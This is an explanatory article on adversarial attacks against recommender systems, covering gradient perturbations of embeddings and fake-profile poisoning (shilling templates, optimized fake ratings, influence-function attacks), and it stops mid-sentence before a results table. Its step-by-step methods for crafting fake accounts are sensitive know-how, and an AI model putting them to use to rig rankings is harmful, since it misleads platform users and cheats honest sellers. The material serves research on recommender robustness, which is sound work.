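# Adversarial attacks on recommender systems: perturbing rating profiles, latent factors and side-information embeddings

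## How a recommender turns identifiers and ratings into a ranked list

A recommender system is software that picks a short ranked list of items, such as films, products, songs or news articles, for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Most learn from records of what people rated, bought or clicked. An adversarial attack deliberately changes something the system uses in order to make its lists worse or to move a particular item up or down in them. This change is called a perturbation. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020), in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, sort published attacks by what they perturb: users' rating profiles, the vectors of numbers that a model learns for users and items, or the vectors that describe side information, such as an item's picture.

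The idea of adversarial perturbation came from image classification, where tiny changes to pixel values can turn a correct label into a wrong one. A basic recommender instead takes user and item identifiers and, sometimes, star ratings. What an attacker could perturb depends on how the recommender turns these inputs into a ranking.

### Stars, clicks and blanks

The raw material is a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. Here is a tiny invented one, with ratings from 1 to 5 stars:

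| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | – | 2 | – |
| User 2 | – | 4 | – | 1 |
| User 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – |

A user's rating profile is the set of filled cells in that user's row, so User 1's profile holds five stars for A and two for C. Real matrices are far emptier. *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) used a dataset of 136,677 users and 20,108 films in which only 0.36% of the cells had an entry.

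Star ratings are explicit feedback, because the user has stated an opinion. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system logs without asking the user. *VBPR* (He and McAuley, 2015) lists purchase histories, bookmarks, browsing logs, search patterns and mouse activity as examples. A matrix of implicit feedback holds a 1 where a user has interacted with an item and a blank everywhere else.

Researchers often convert star ratings into implicit data, but their rules differ. Liang and colleagues kept film ratings of four stars or more as 1s and discarded the rest. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, counted any rating or review as a 1. User 1's two-star rating of Item C would be dropped under the first rule but count in C's favour under the second. An attacker who planted one-star ratings to bury a product would therefore add nothing to the first dataset and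 would promote the product in the second.

*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) points out that a blank in an implicit-feedback matrix can mean that the user dislikes the item or has never come across it, and the data don't distinguish the two.

### From an identifier to a score

Matrix factorization (MF) is the standard model for predicting missing ratings, and most published attacks are tested on it. It keeps two tables of numbers, one with a row for each user and one with a row for each item. These rows are called latent factors, or embeddings. Rendle and colleagues tried rows of 8 to 128 numbers. The model uses an identifier (ID) only to look up a row. Renumbering the users and moving their rows to match would leave every score the same, so a change like "user 7 plus 0.01" has no meaning.

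Having fetched the rows, the model multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. In the notation of He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, the score of item i for user u is

ŷ_ui = p_u · q_i

where p_u is the user's vector and q_i the item's. (Some versions add a constant for each user and each item.) To rank the catalogue for one user, the system computes this score for every item and sorts.

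A small example can illustrate most of what follows. Let p_u = (1.0, 0.5), and let items i and j have q_i = (0.8, 0.4) and q_j = (0.6, 0.6). Item i scores 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 and item j scores 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so item i ranks first by a margin of 0.1.

An obvious way to learn the numbers in the tables is to treat the blanks as 0s and fit a model that outputs 1 for the filled cells and 0 for the others. Rendle and colleagues object that this trains the model to output 0 for every item the system might later recommend. A model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly would score all these items 0 and could not rank them. The approach works only because the usual precautions against overfitting prevent a perfect fit.

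Their alternative, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), trains on comparisons. Each training example is a triple (u, i, j): a user, an item that the user has interacted with, and an item that the user has not. The assumption is that u prefers i to j. The loss for one triple, in the form to be minimized, is

−ln σ(ŷ_ui − ŷ_uj)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The full loss sums this over the triples and adds a penalty on large parameters. (Rendle and colleagues state the same criterion with the sign flipped, as something to maximize.)

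In the example, the margin of 0.1 gives σ = 0.525 and a loss of 0.64. A margin of 2 would give a loss of 0.13, and a margin of −2, with the items in the wrong order, would give a loss of 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.0 and 100.9 would give the same loss as 1.0 and 0.9. The BPR loss is a smooth substitute for counting the pairs in the right order, which is what the measure called AUC does. A count changes in jumps, so it gives the training procedure no slope to follow.

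Training then reduces the loss by gradient descent. For one triple, a step adds a small multiple of q_i − q_j to the user's vector p_u, adds a small multiple of p_u to the item vector q_i, and subtracts that same multiple of p_u from q_j. In the example, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty term widens the margin from 0.10 to about 0.22. Training repeats this over many randomly drawn triples. Anyone who can compute these gradients can also use them to increase the loss, as the gradient attacks described below do.

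### Models that read the profile

MF uses each user's rating profile during training to fit p_u. At prediction time, the system needs only the user's ID to fetch that row. A user who arrives after training has no row, and Liang and colleagues note that the system normally has to run a further optimization to fit one from the new user's clicks.

Their own model is instead an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input is the user's whole row of the matrix, which holds a 0 or 1 for every item in the catalogue. An encoder turns this row into 200 numbers, and a decoder turns those into a score for every item. The model has no table of users, so a new user's row can be fed in like any other.

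Sequence models also use the profile, but keep its items in order. Kang and McAuley's model, SASRec, takes the user's most recent items (up to 200 on one film dataset and 50 on the others), fetches a learned vector for each and adds a vector that marks its position in the sequence. Attention layers blend these vectors with weights that depend on the vectors, so an old but relevant purchase can outweigh a recent irrelevant one. The output replaces p_u, and the model scores each item by an inner product, as MF does. Kang and McAuley also tried adding a learned vector for each user and saw no improvement, presumably because the item history already supplied the useful information.

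This difference affects how soon an attacker's change can alter the recommendations. If someone inserts an odd click into a user's history, an MF system with frozen vectors will produce the same scores until the operator retrains the model or refits that user's row. An autoencoder or a sequence model can respond at the next request. The collaborative denoising autoencoder, one of the baselines that Liang and colleagues tested, is a mixed design that reads the click history and also keeps a learned vector for each user.

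Side information can add a term to the score. In He and McAuley's model, a separate network turns an item's photograph into a feature vector f_i, and the score becomes p_u · q_i + θ_u · (E f_i). The learned matrix E reduces f_i to fewer dimensions, and θ_u represents the user's visual tastes.

### The attack on images

The recipe that recommender researchers set out to borrow starts from a trained image classifier f with parameters θ, an image x and its correct label y. The attacker looks for a change δ, the same shape as the image, that makes the classifier's loss ℓ as large as possible without exceeding a budget ε:

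maximize ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of δ. Under the max norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the ordinary length of δ, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could change any model's output by replacing the whole picture. In a "targeted" attack, the attacker instead minimizes the loss for one particular wrong label.

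Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got around the difficulty by pretending that the loss is a straight slope near x. On a straight slope the best move under the max norm is to push every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

Here ∇ₓ ℓ is the gradient, the list of slopes of ℓ with respect to each pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one pass of backpropagation. Under the L2 norm, the same reasoning gives ε times the gradient divided by its length, and He and colleagues adapted this version for recommenders. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the sign method was designed for speed rather than to find the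 smallest change that would work.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change has any effect. The model scores an input by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. Shifting each of n pixel values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each value changes by only ε, but the total grows with the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 0.007 the score rises by more than a thousand times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because it is as likely to go against the weights as with them.

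They used that ε of 0.007 to make GoogLeNet, a large image network, change its label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". It corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Their error rates on handwritten digits come from a much larger budget, ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which visibly alters the digits but leaves them legible. At that budget, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong and a stronger network got 89.4% wrong. Training the stronger network on digits with random noise barely helped, as it still got between 86.2% and 90.4% wrong, depending on the noise.

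The straight-slope assumption fails when the loss surface bends within the budget. The multi-step version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ) )

where the projection Π pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the budget. For the max norm this is mere clipping. Take a pixel that starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. Three upward steps bring it to 0.53, and a fourth, to 0.54, gets cut back to 0.53.

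Mądry and colleagues tested whether this procedure finds the worst case or just a bad one. For each of five test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points inside the budget, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. From this they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. The conjecture rests on two small image datasets and no recommender data, but it is a good reason to distrust any robustness claim tested only against the single-step method.

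### When the attacker strikes, and what the attacker knows

The attacks on images described above are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker puts false data into the training set, so the model is corrupted during training. Deldjoo and colleagues distinguish the two by this timing, and for recommenders the category depends on the type of model. Editing a user's history is poisoning against MF, which uses the edited data only in training, but it can be evasion against an autoencoder, which takes the history as input at every request.

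In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient ∇ₓ ℓ directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, and must either probe the system with chosen inputs or train a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target. This often works. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models with different architectures and different training data tend to misclassify the same examples. White-box access still helps the attacker. Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist attack, and their digit classifier kept 89% accuracy against white-box attacks and more than 95% against black-box ones. On small colour photographs, the figures were 46% and 64%.

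### Measuring the damage

Ranking quality varies by degree, whereas a classifier's label for an image is either right or wrong. The usual test is to hide an item the user chose, have the model produce a ranked list, and check the hidden item's position. Hit rate at 10 is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the top ten. nDCG also accounts for the position. Each hidden item at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to a total, which is divided by the best possible total so that a perfect list scores 1. With one hidden item, the score is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.29 at rank 10.

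nDCG and hit rate at 10 can give different pictures of the same attack. Suppose item i from the earlier example is the hidden item and ranks first, just ahead of j, until a perturbation overcomes the 0.1 margin and swaps them. For that user, nDCG falls by 37%, while hit rate at 10 stays the same. Attack experiments also use "hit rate" to mean the share of users whose top ten contains the target item, which is the item the attacker wants to promote. In that sense, a higher hit rate means a more successful attack.

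Accuracy scores depend heavily on how many items are ranked. Kang and McAuley ranked each hidden item against only 100 random others to save computation, so a list in random order would have a hit rate at 10 of about 10%. With all 3,416 films in their smallest dataset ranked, that rate would be 0.3%. Their model's 82% on that dataset therefore isn't comparable with results from studies that rank every item, as Liang and colleagues did, and neither is the size of a drop in accuracy under attack.

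## Why image-style perturbation fails on identifiers and ratings

When He and colleagues adapted the image attack to recommenders in 2018, they argued that it could not be applied directly to the input. They treat a model trained with BPR as a classifier that takes a triple (u, i, j) and decides whether user u prefers item i to item j. An image-style attack would add a small change to the triple, which they argue makes no sense because IDs are only labels. Noise on a photograph leaves its content and the right answer unchanged, whereas replacing u with another user u′ produces a different triple, whose right answer may differ. There is therefore no small, meaning-preserving change that an attacker could find with a gradient. He and colleagues conclude that the perturbation should be applied deeper in the model, to the vectors it has learned for users and items.

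In their survey, Deldjoo et al. repeat the argument, saying that an ID plus δ can give a new user's ID. He et al. wrote about user IDs, item IDs and other categorical variables, and the survey adds ratings to the inputs that an attacker supposedly can't perturb. The argument is sound for IDs but much weaker for ratings.

### Swapping a user and editing a profile

Take the three-user matrix from earlier, in which User 1 rated items A and C, User 2 rated B and D, and User 3 rated A and B. For the triple (User 1, A, B), the right answer under BPR's assumption is A, because User 1 has rated A and not B. Put User 2 in the same triple and the right answer becomes B. Put User 3 in and there is no right answer, since that user has rated both. A model whose output changes after such a swap is working properly, so the swap can't count as an attack on it. Nor does it help to choose a nearby number,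 since the numbering is arbitrary. (Semantic identifiers, short codes computed from an item's content, are an exception.)

Now suppose someone adds four stars for item D to User 1's profile. User 1's tastes haven't changed, and the record of them differs in only one cell. Ratings have an order, so four stars is closer to five than one star is. We can also measure the distance between two profiles by counting the cells in which they differ. An attacker can therefore have a budget, such as "at most three changed cells", and the objection about changing the input's meaning is much weaker.

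Rating scales are too coarse for image-style perturbation. Discreteness alone can't be the obstacle, because pixel values are also discrete. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards any information finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to a smaller change. Their panda attack moved each value by about one such step, or 0.4% of the range. The smallest step on a scale of 1 to 5 stars is a quarter of the range, about 64 times as large.

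A rating profile also has far fewer values to change than a colour photograph, which has about 150,000. In MovieLens 100K, a standard film dataset, 943 users gave 100,000 ratings, or about 106 each. An attacker editing one of these profiles must therefore rely on a few coarse changes instead of many negligible ones.

Preprocessing can make the possible rating changes even coarser. If it keeps only ratings of four stars or more, changing a five to a four has no effect, but changing a four to a three removes the film from the profile.

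### Gradients can still choose a discrete change

Text models have the same difficulty, since characters and words are labels too. *HotFlip* (2017) shows that an attacker can still use gradients. The method represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that character and 0s everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b then means adding −1 in one position and +1 in another. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that the attacker runs the model forward and backward once to get the gradient of the loss, then uses it to estimate how much every possible swap would increase the loss. The attacker uses the gradient only to choose the swap, so the replacement is always a real character that anyone could type.

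A jump from 0 to 1 is large, so a linear estimate of its effect can be wrong. HotFlip therefore searches over sequences of swaps and keeps those that raise the loss most. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) considered gradient methods unsuited to discrete data and built a different search for attacks that add or remove links in a network. But a rough estimate is still useful if the attacker can check it. For a recommender that takes the profile as input, such as an autoencoder, the same gradient calculation could rank every click that an attacker might add or delete.

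For the user ID, the calculation estimates how much the score for item i would change if user u′ replaced user u. For MF, the estimate is exact because the score is linear in the user's vector. But this change is just the difference between the two users' scores, which is not a useful quantity.

### A perturbed one-hot vector is a perturbed embedding

There is a way to add a small number to an ID after all. Write user u as a one-hot vector e_u with a position for every user, and let P be the table of user vectors, one per row. Looking up the user's latent factors is then a matrix multiplication, p_u = e_u P. The entries of e_u are ordinary numbers, and nothing in the arithmetic prevents adding a small δ to them:

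(e_u + δ)P = e_u P + δP = p_u + δP

The result is the user's own vector plus a shift, so perturbing the one-hot input of an MF model amounts to perturbing its latent factors.

In the earlier example, p_u = (1.0, 0.5) and item i outscored item j by 1.0 to 0.9. Suppose another user has the vector (0.2, 1.0), and let δ be −0.4 in the first user's position and +0.4 in the second's. The lookup then returns 0.6 × (1.0, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.2, 1.0) = (0.68, 0.70). Item i now scores 0.824 and item j scores 0.828, so item j ranks higher. However, no login produces this input, which is 60% one user and 40% another.

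Park and Chang (2018), in *Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval*, trained models on perturbations of this kind. Their method, AdvIR, covers web search, question answering and recommendation. For text, they describe the perturbed input as a mixture of words. They suggest, but did not test, that people might be able to interpret such perturbations. For example, if the worst change to "king" were "minus man plus woman", that would show the model was sensitive to gender.

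Park and Chang say their method, AdvIR, differs from that of He and colleagues because it perturbs the input rather than the parameters. The derivation for MF shows little difference between the two, and Deldjoo and colleagues' table of published methods lists AdvIR among those that perturb user and item embeddings.

The two routes do measure the budget differently. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to p_u, written as a column. Under an L2 limit, perturbing the latent factors directly moves them by ε g/‖g‖. Going through the one-hot vector, the gradient is Pg, which holds one number for each user, and the resulting shift in the latent factors is

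ε PᵀP g / ‖P g‖

The matrix PᵀP stretches the shift in directions where users' vectors are large. It also makes the shift scale with the user vectors, so doubling them all doubles the shift.

This scaling matters in adversarial training because a model can make a fixed-size perturbation negligible by learning very large embeddings, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) noticed in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They rescaled the embeddings to prevent this. Perturbing the one-hot input also avoids the problem, and it suits models whose inputs mix IDs with ordinary numbers.

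Park and Chang's recommendation experiments used MovieLens 100K, with one-hot vectors of 943 positions for users and 1,683 for items, latent factors of only five numbers, and ε = 0.01. Of AdvIR's top three recommendations, 43.9% were relevant, compared with 32.9% for plain BPR and 40.0% for IRGAN, in which one network picks hard negative examples for another. AdvIR also picks harder negatives than BPR does, so the perturbations can't explain the whole gap. But AdvIR still beat IRGAN when its negatives were drawn at random, which suggests that the perturbations helped. All of these figures measure accuracy on ordinary test data, and Park and Chang did not test any attack on the finished recommender.

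### In matrix factorization, the profile acts only through retraining

A larger obstacle than the discreteness of ratings may be that a trained matrix factorization (MF) model doesn't take the rating profile as input. It looks up the user's learned vector p_u instead, so an attacker could not perturb a profile as one perturbs a photograph, even if ratings were nearly continuous.

A model with one latent factor shows what refitting does. Suppose it fits star ratings by least squares, and the items' numbers q_i stay fixed. The best value for the user is

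p_u = Σ q_i r_ui / (λ + Σ q_i²)

where r_ui is the user's rating of item i, the sums run over the items in the profile, and λ sets the penalty on large parameters. User 1 gave A five stars and C two. With q_A = 1, q_C = 2 and λ = 1, p_u comes to (5 + 4)/6 = 1.5. If someone changes the rating of A to four stars, the next refit lowers p_u to 8/6, or 1.33. If the profile held twenty more items with q_i = 1, the same edit would shift p_u by only 0.04.

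An attacker on the whole system therefore faces one optimization inside another. Let X be the real rating matrix, X′ the altered one, L the training loss and A the attacker's goal:

maximize A(θ*(X′)) over all X′ within the budget, where θ*(X′) minimizes L(θ; X′)

In the image attack, the parameters θ were fixed, and one pass of backpropagation gave the gradient. Here the attacker must retrain the model with each candidate X′ to measure its effect. In *Adversarial Recommendation*, Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018) optimized the ratings of fake accounts but had no direct gradient from the goal back to the ratings. They estimated one by perturbing the fake ratings in several directions and refitting the model after each change. Zügner and colleagues faced the same nested problem, because the networks they attacked learn from the same data on which they later make predictions.

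The attack is still possible, but it takes more computation and time. Autoencoders and sequence models don't have this obstacle, so the only remaining difficulty is that the changes are coarse.

### One user's ratings affect other users

When an operator refits MF, User 1's rating of A helps determine q_A, which enters every user's score for A. Altering one photograph, by contrast, doesn't change a trained classifier's label for the next. Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that the dependence between users may protect the system, because a prediction rests on many people's ratings, or may let an attack on one user spread to others. The slides for *Adversarial Attacks on an oblivious recommender*, a conference talk by Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2019), list "cascading effects", followed by a question mark, among the difficulties peculiar to recommendation.

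Experiments show both effects. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) sorts users into clusters and uses fake accounts to change one cluster's predicted rating for a target item. When the study held the number of genuine ratings for that item constant and varied the ratio of genuine to fake users in the cluster, the attack became harder with more genuine users. Predicted ratings in the other clusters barely changed. Within the target cluster, the attack also affected untargeted items, and the effect on each was roughly linear in the correlation between its vector and the target item's.

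Christakopoulou and Banerjee found a similar spread among users. When they optimized fake ratings to lower an item's score for the one user the model had scored highest, the item's scores for its other top users also fell. So an attack can weaken as genuine data accumulates around its target and still affect similar users and items.

Noise on latent factors misses much of this. The method of He and colleagues applies the limit ε to each vector separately, so every user and item vector can move the full distance in its own worst direction at once. Real ratings link these moves, because an attacker who shifts one user's vector by rating a film also shifts the film's vector, which changes the film's scores for users the attacker did not target.

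### Nothing corresponds to "invisible to the eye"

In image attacks, a small ε keeps the correct label the same, since a panda with imperceptible noise is still a panda, and keeps people from noticing the change. Deldjoo and colleagues leave open how to apply the idea of an imperceptible change to recommenders.

An image perturbation can be called imperceptible if it is smaller than the smallest step the file can record, but this definition doesn't help with ratings because a rating system records every change it permits. Inspecting the data doesn't help much either, because nobody can judge a matrix of a million cells by eye, and users don't normally see each other's full profiles. The perturbation has to go unnoticed by whoever runs the platform's fraud checks.

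Researchers have used statistical tests instead. Zügner and colleagues limit the number of changed entries but consider that insufficient, because a difficult target may require many changes. They also use a statistical test to check that the altered network keeps its degree distribution, or how many links its nodes have. For fake accounts, Christakopoulou and Banerjee want the ratings to be distributed like those of real users. They also compare the ten largest eigenvalues of the item-correlation matrices, which show which items tend to receive similar ratings.

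These tests address only concealment, not whether the correct recommendations stay the same. Adding fake accounts, however many, doesn't change what real users like, so the same recommendations would still suit them. Fake accounts therefore hardly raise the problem that rules out swapping IDs, which is that the change alters the input's meaning. That problem returns when someone edits a real person's history, because enough edits would describe a person with different tastes.

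### Perturbing parameters tests something else

Adding noise to learned latent factors tests how much the ranking depends on the exact values that training happened to produce, whereas altering an input such as a photograph tests what an outsider could do to the system.

He and colleagues were mainly interested in the latter. They expected a robust model to barely react to small changes in its parameters, so when they found that calculated noise did far more harm than random noise, they interpreted it as a sign that the model had overfitted its training data. In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) explicitly exclude an adversary who gets into the system and changes its parameters. The parameters might instead change through ordinary updates, as when the operator adds new users or products.

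Miyato and colleagues had applied the same approach to text two years before He and colleagues. They were equally frank that a perturbed word vector corresponds to no word and that an adversary presumably can't reach the layer that holds it. They therefore stopped presenting their training method as a defence and offered it only as regularization, to help a model generalize better. On film reviews, a version that can also learn from unlabelled text cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

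He and colleagues added noise directly to the vectors of a finished model. Their experiment involved no malicious users and no model update. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless cites them when suggesting that a few malicious users could cause a model update with the same large loss of accuracy. Anyone who could write to the model's vectors would have no reason to respect a limit of ε, and could put any item at the top of any list.

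If no shift of size ε or less can change a ranking, then fake ratings that move the vectors by less than ε can't change it either. This guarantee requires a fixed scale for the vectors. Doubling every user vector and halving every item vector leaves all MF scores unchanged, but a shift of size ε in an item vector then changes the scores twice as much. If the test does find a harmful shift, a real attack may still be impossible, because there may be no plausible set of ratings that would produce that shift.

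### The places left to perturb

Deldjoo and colleagues' table records where each of 21 methods, including defences and work on privacy and fairness, applies its perturbation. One of them perturbs both latent factors and side information, so it counts twice here:

| Where the perturbation goes | What changes | When it affects the ranking | Methods in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating profiles | Which cells have entries, and their values | After retraining in MF; at the next request in models that read the profile | 2 |
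| Latent factors | p_u + δ or q_i + δ | At once | 15 |
| Side-information embeddings | The vector that represents an image, text or attributes | At once | 5 |

The count understates the work on profiles because the table omits hand-designed fake profiles, which researchers have studied since the early 2000s. Among optimized perturbations, though, most of the work targeted numbers that an outsider has no ordinary way to change.

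Ge and colleagues use slightly different categories: model parameters, content data and learned data poisoning. Their content data category covers the content itself, such as the wording of a review, while the earlier survey's corresponding category covers the vectors computed from content. The distinction matters for judging a threat because a seller can upload an altered photograph but can't normally edit the feature vector that the platform computes from it.

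Image-style perturbation also needs the least adaptation for photographs, because an attacker can backpropagate the ranking loss through the feature vector to the pixels. Text and tags are discrete, as user IDs are, but unlike IDs, words have synonyms, so a reviewer can change the wording and keep the meaning.

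## Adding fake rating profiles to the training data

Someone who can't reach a model's vectors or log in as other people can still register accounts and rate things. In a fake profile attack, also called shilling, the attacker adds rows to the rating matrix, one for each invented user, and waits for the operator to retrain the model on the enlarged matrix. The real users' rows stay as they were. (Changing those would mean getting into their accounts, which is a different attack.)

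In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) define the attacker's budget with three limits. If the system has m real users, the attacker may add αm fake ones, each fake user may rate at most B items, and each rating must lie within the system's scale. With 10,000 real users, α = 0.01 and B = 20, the attacker can add 100 accounts and at most 2,000 ratings. The cap on ratings per account matters because an account that has rated half the catalogue would stand out.

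Most of this research concerns "push" attacks, which are meant to get a target item recommended more often. "Nuke" attacks are meant to get it recommended less often. Li and colleagues also consider an attacker whose only aim is to move the system's predictions for unrated items as far as possible from what they would have been without the attack.

### The parts of a fake profile

A fake profile has up to three parts. The target item gets the highest rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. Selected items are ones the intended audience is known to like, and rating them highly makes the fake user resemble that audience. Filler items make up the rest of the profile.

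Ratings of items other than the target matter in neighbourhood recommenders, the older systems that researchers attacked first. These systems predict a user's rating from the ratings of similar users and measure similarity on the items that both users have rated. An account that had rated only the target item would have no rated items in common with someone who hadn't rated it, so it couldn't influence that person's recommendations.

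Four hand-designed templates for push attacks became standard:

| Template | Selected items | Filler items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random items, rated around the average for the whole system |
| Average | None | Random items, each rated around its own average |
| Bandwagon | A few very popular items, with top ratings | Random items, rated around the average for the whole system |
| Segment | Items that one audience likes, with top ratings | Random items, with the lowest rating |

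To push a horror film with the segment template, for example, an attacker would have each fake user give five stars to the target and some well-known horror films, and one star to random other films. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the random and average templates to Lam and Riedl, and the bandwagon and segment templates to Mobasher and colleagues.

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, tested a version of the random template on Gowalla, a dataset of people's check-ins at places. Each fake user had check-ins at the target places and some random others. With one fake user for every hundred real ones, the template promoted the targets in some recommenders, but its results were inconsistent across models. This is unsurprising because a template isn't based on how the attacked model learns.

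### One fake rating in a one-factor model

The refitting formula for users, given earlier, also works for items if the two swap roles. In a model with one latent factor, with the users' factors p_u held fixed, the best factor for item i is

q_i = Σ p_u r_ui / (λ + Σ p_u²)

where the sums run over the users who rated the item and λ is the penalty on large parameters. Suppose the ratings are centred, so that 0 means an average rating and +2 means the top of the scale. An item has four raters, each with factor 1, who all gave it a 0. With λ = 1, its factor is 0/(1 + 4) = 0, and the model predicts an average rating from everyone.

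Adding a fake rater who also has factor 1 and gives the item +2 raises the item's factor from 0 to 2/(1 + 5) = 0.33. A second fake rater raises it by another 0.24, to 4/(1 + 6) = 0.57, and more such accounts can never push it past 2. The predicted rating is p_u q_i, so the first account raises the prediction by a third of a star for a user with factor 1. It lowers the prediction by the same amount for a user with factor −1, who has opposite tastes.

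An item's factor is harder to move when the item already has many ratings. If 400 people had given the item a 0, one fake rating would raise its factor to only 2/402, or 0.005, and the attacker would need about 80 accounts to reach 0.33.

The example simply gave the fake rater a factor of 1, but an attacker can't set that number directly. The model learns it from the fake user's other ratings, and this is what selected and filler items do in MF. If the fake user also gives +2 to one other item, whose factor is 1, the model will fit a user factor of 2/(1 + 1) = 1. (The target adds nothing to this sum while its own factor is 0.)

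Training continues after the target's factor rises to 0.33. The next fit raises the fake user's factor from 1 to 1.26, which in turn raises the target's factor to 0.38. The real users' factors and the filler item's factor also shift, and the cycle repeats until the values stop changing. The attacker therefore faces the two-level problem described earlier, and can't solve it by trying every possible set of profiles. Even if the data records clicks instead of star ratings, 131 fake users and 14,000 items allow 2 to the power of 1.8 million different sets.

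### Differentiating through the trained factors

Li and colleagues attacked MF models trained by alternating minimization, which fits all the user vectors with the item vectors fixed, then the item vectors with the user vectors fixed, and so on. When this procedure has converged, every item vector satisfies the many-factor version of the formula above. Li and colleagues differentiate that condition with respect to one fake rating, treating the user vectors as constants. For a fake user f with vector p_f, this gives

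∂q_i/∂r_fi = (λI + Σ p_u p_uᵀ)⁻¹ p_f

where I is the identity matrix and the sum covers everyone who rated item i, real or fake. In the one-factor example with one fake rater, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + 5), so each extra star moves the item's factor by 1/6. Two stars move it by 2/6, which agrees with the direct calculation.

A change in q_i changes each real user's predicted rating, and each of those changes helps or hurts the attacker's goal by some amount. Using the chain rule, the attacker adds up these effects to find whether to raise or lower each fake rating. The attacker then follows the same multi-step method as on images, clipping each rating to the permitted range, but has to retrain the model after every step.

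Choosing which B items each fake user should rate is harder than choosing the ratings, because the choice of items can't be adjusted in small steps. In their basic version, Li and colleagues picked the items at random and optimized only the ratings. Real people rate popular films far more often than obscure ones, so a paired t-test on which items the two groups had rated distinguished fake users from real ones (p < 0.05).

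A second version imitates real users. It draws the fake ratings from a probability distribution proportional to

exp( −Σ (r_fi − ξ_i)² / 2σ_i² + β · gain )

where ξ_i and σ_i² are the mean and variance of real users' ratings for item i, "gain" measures how well the attack works, and the sum runs over all fake users and items. A small β produces ordinary-looking profiles that do little, and a large β produces more effective ones that look stranger. Sampling from this distribution exactly is impractical, so Li and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps and adds random noise to each. At the end, they keep each fake user's B largest ratings in absolute value and discard the others.

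With β = 0.6, the t-test no longer showed a significant difference between the fake and real accounts (p was about 0.7). This is weak evidence that the fake accounts were well disguised, because the test compares only which items the accounts rated. Li and colleagues suggest that a defender could look for unusual correlations.

The experiments used a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. Both versions of the attack did more damage than fake users with random ratings, and the imitating version did slightly less than the basic one. The attacker knew the algorithm, its settings and every real rating, so the results estimate the worst case.

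### Whole-number ratings and the top ten

A seller gains little if an item climbs from 500th to 100th place in a user's ranking. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), Fang, Gong and Liu argue that Li and colleagues' method wastes effort on such changes because it targets predicted ratings across the whole matrix. Their attack tries to maximize the number of real users whose top ten includes the target item. Because that number changes in jumps, they replace it with a smooth loss that compares the target's predicted rating with that of each item currently in the user's top ten.

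Ratings also have to be whole numbers, which rules out gradient steps, so Fang and colleagues first let them take any value from 0 to the maximum and add a penalty that pushes most of them towards 0. The 20 items with the largest values become the filler items. The method then discards these values, gives the target the top rating and gives each filler item a random rating drawn around that item's real average, so that the profile looks normal. The optimization therefore chooses only which items to rate, whereas in the basic version of the earlier attack it chose only the ratings. The procedure builds one fake user at a time and adds each to the data before starting the next.

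The "influence function" in the title estimates, without retraining, how a trained model's prediction would change if one training example were missing. It combines the gradient of that example's loss with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Fang and colleagues use it to find the 400 real users whose ratings most affect predictions for the target, then optimize the attack against only those users.

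They tested the attack on ten random target businesses in a Yelp dataset. Without an attack, a target appeared in the top ten of 0.15% of real users. The table shows that percentage after each attack:

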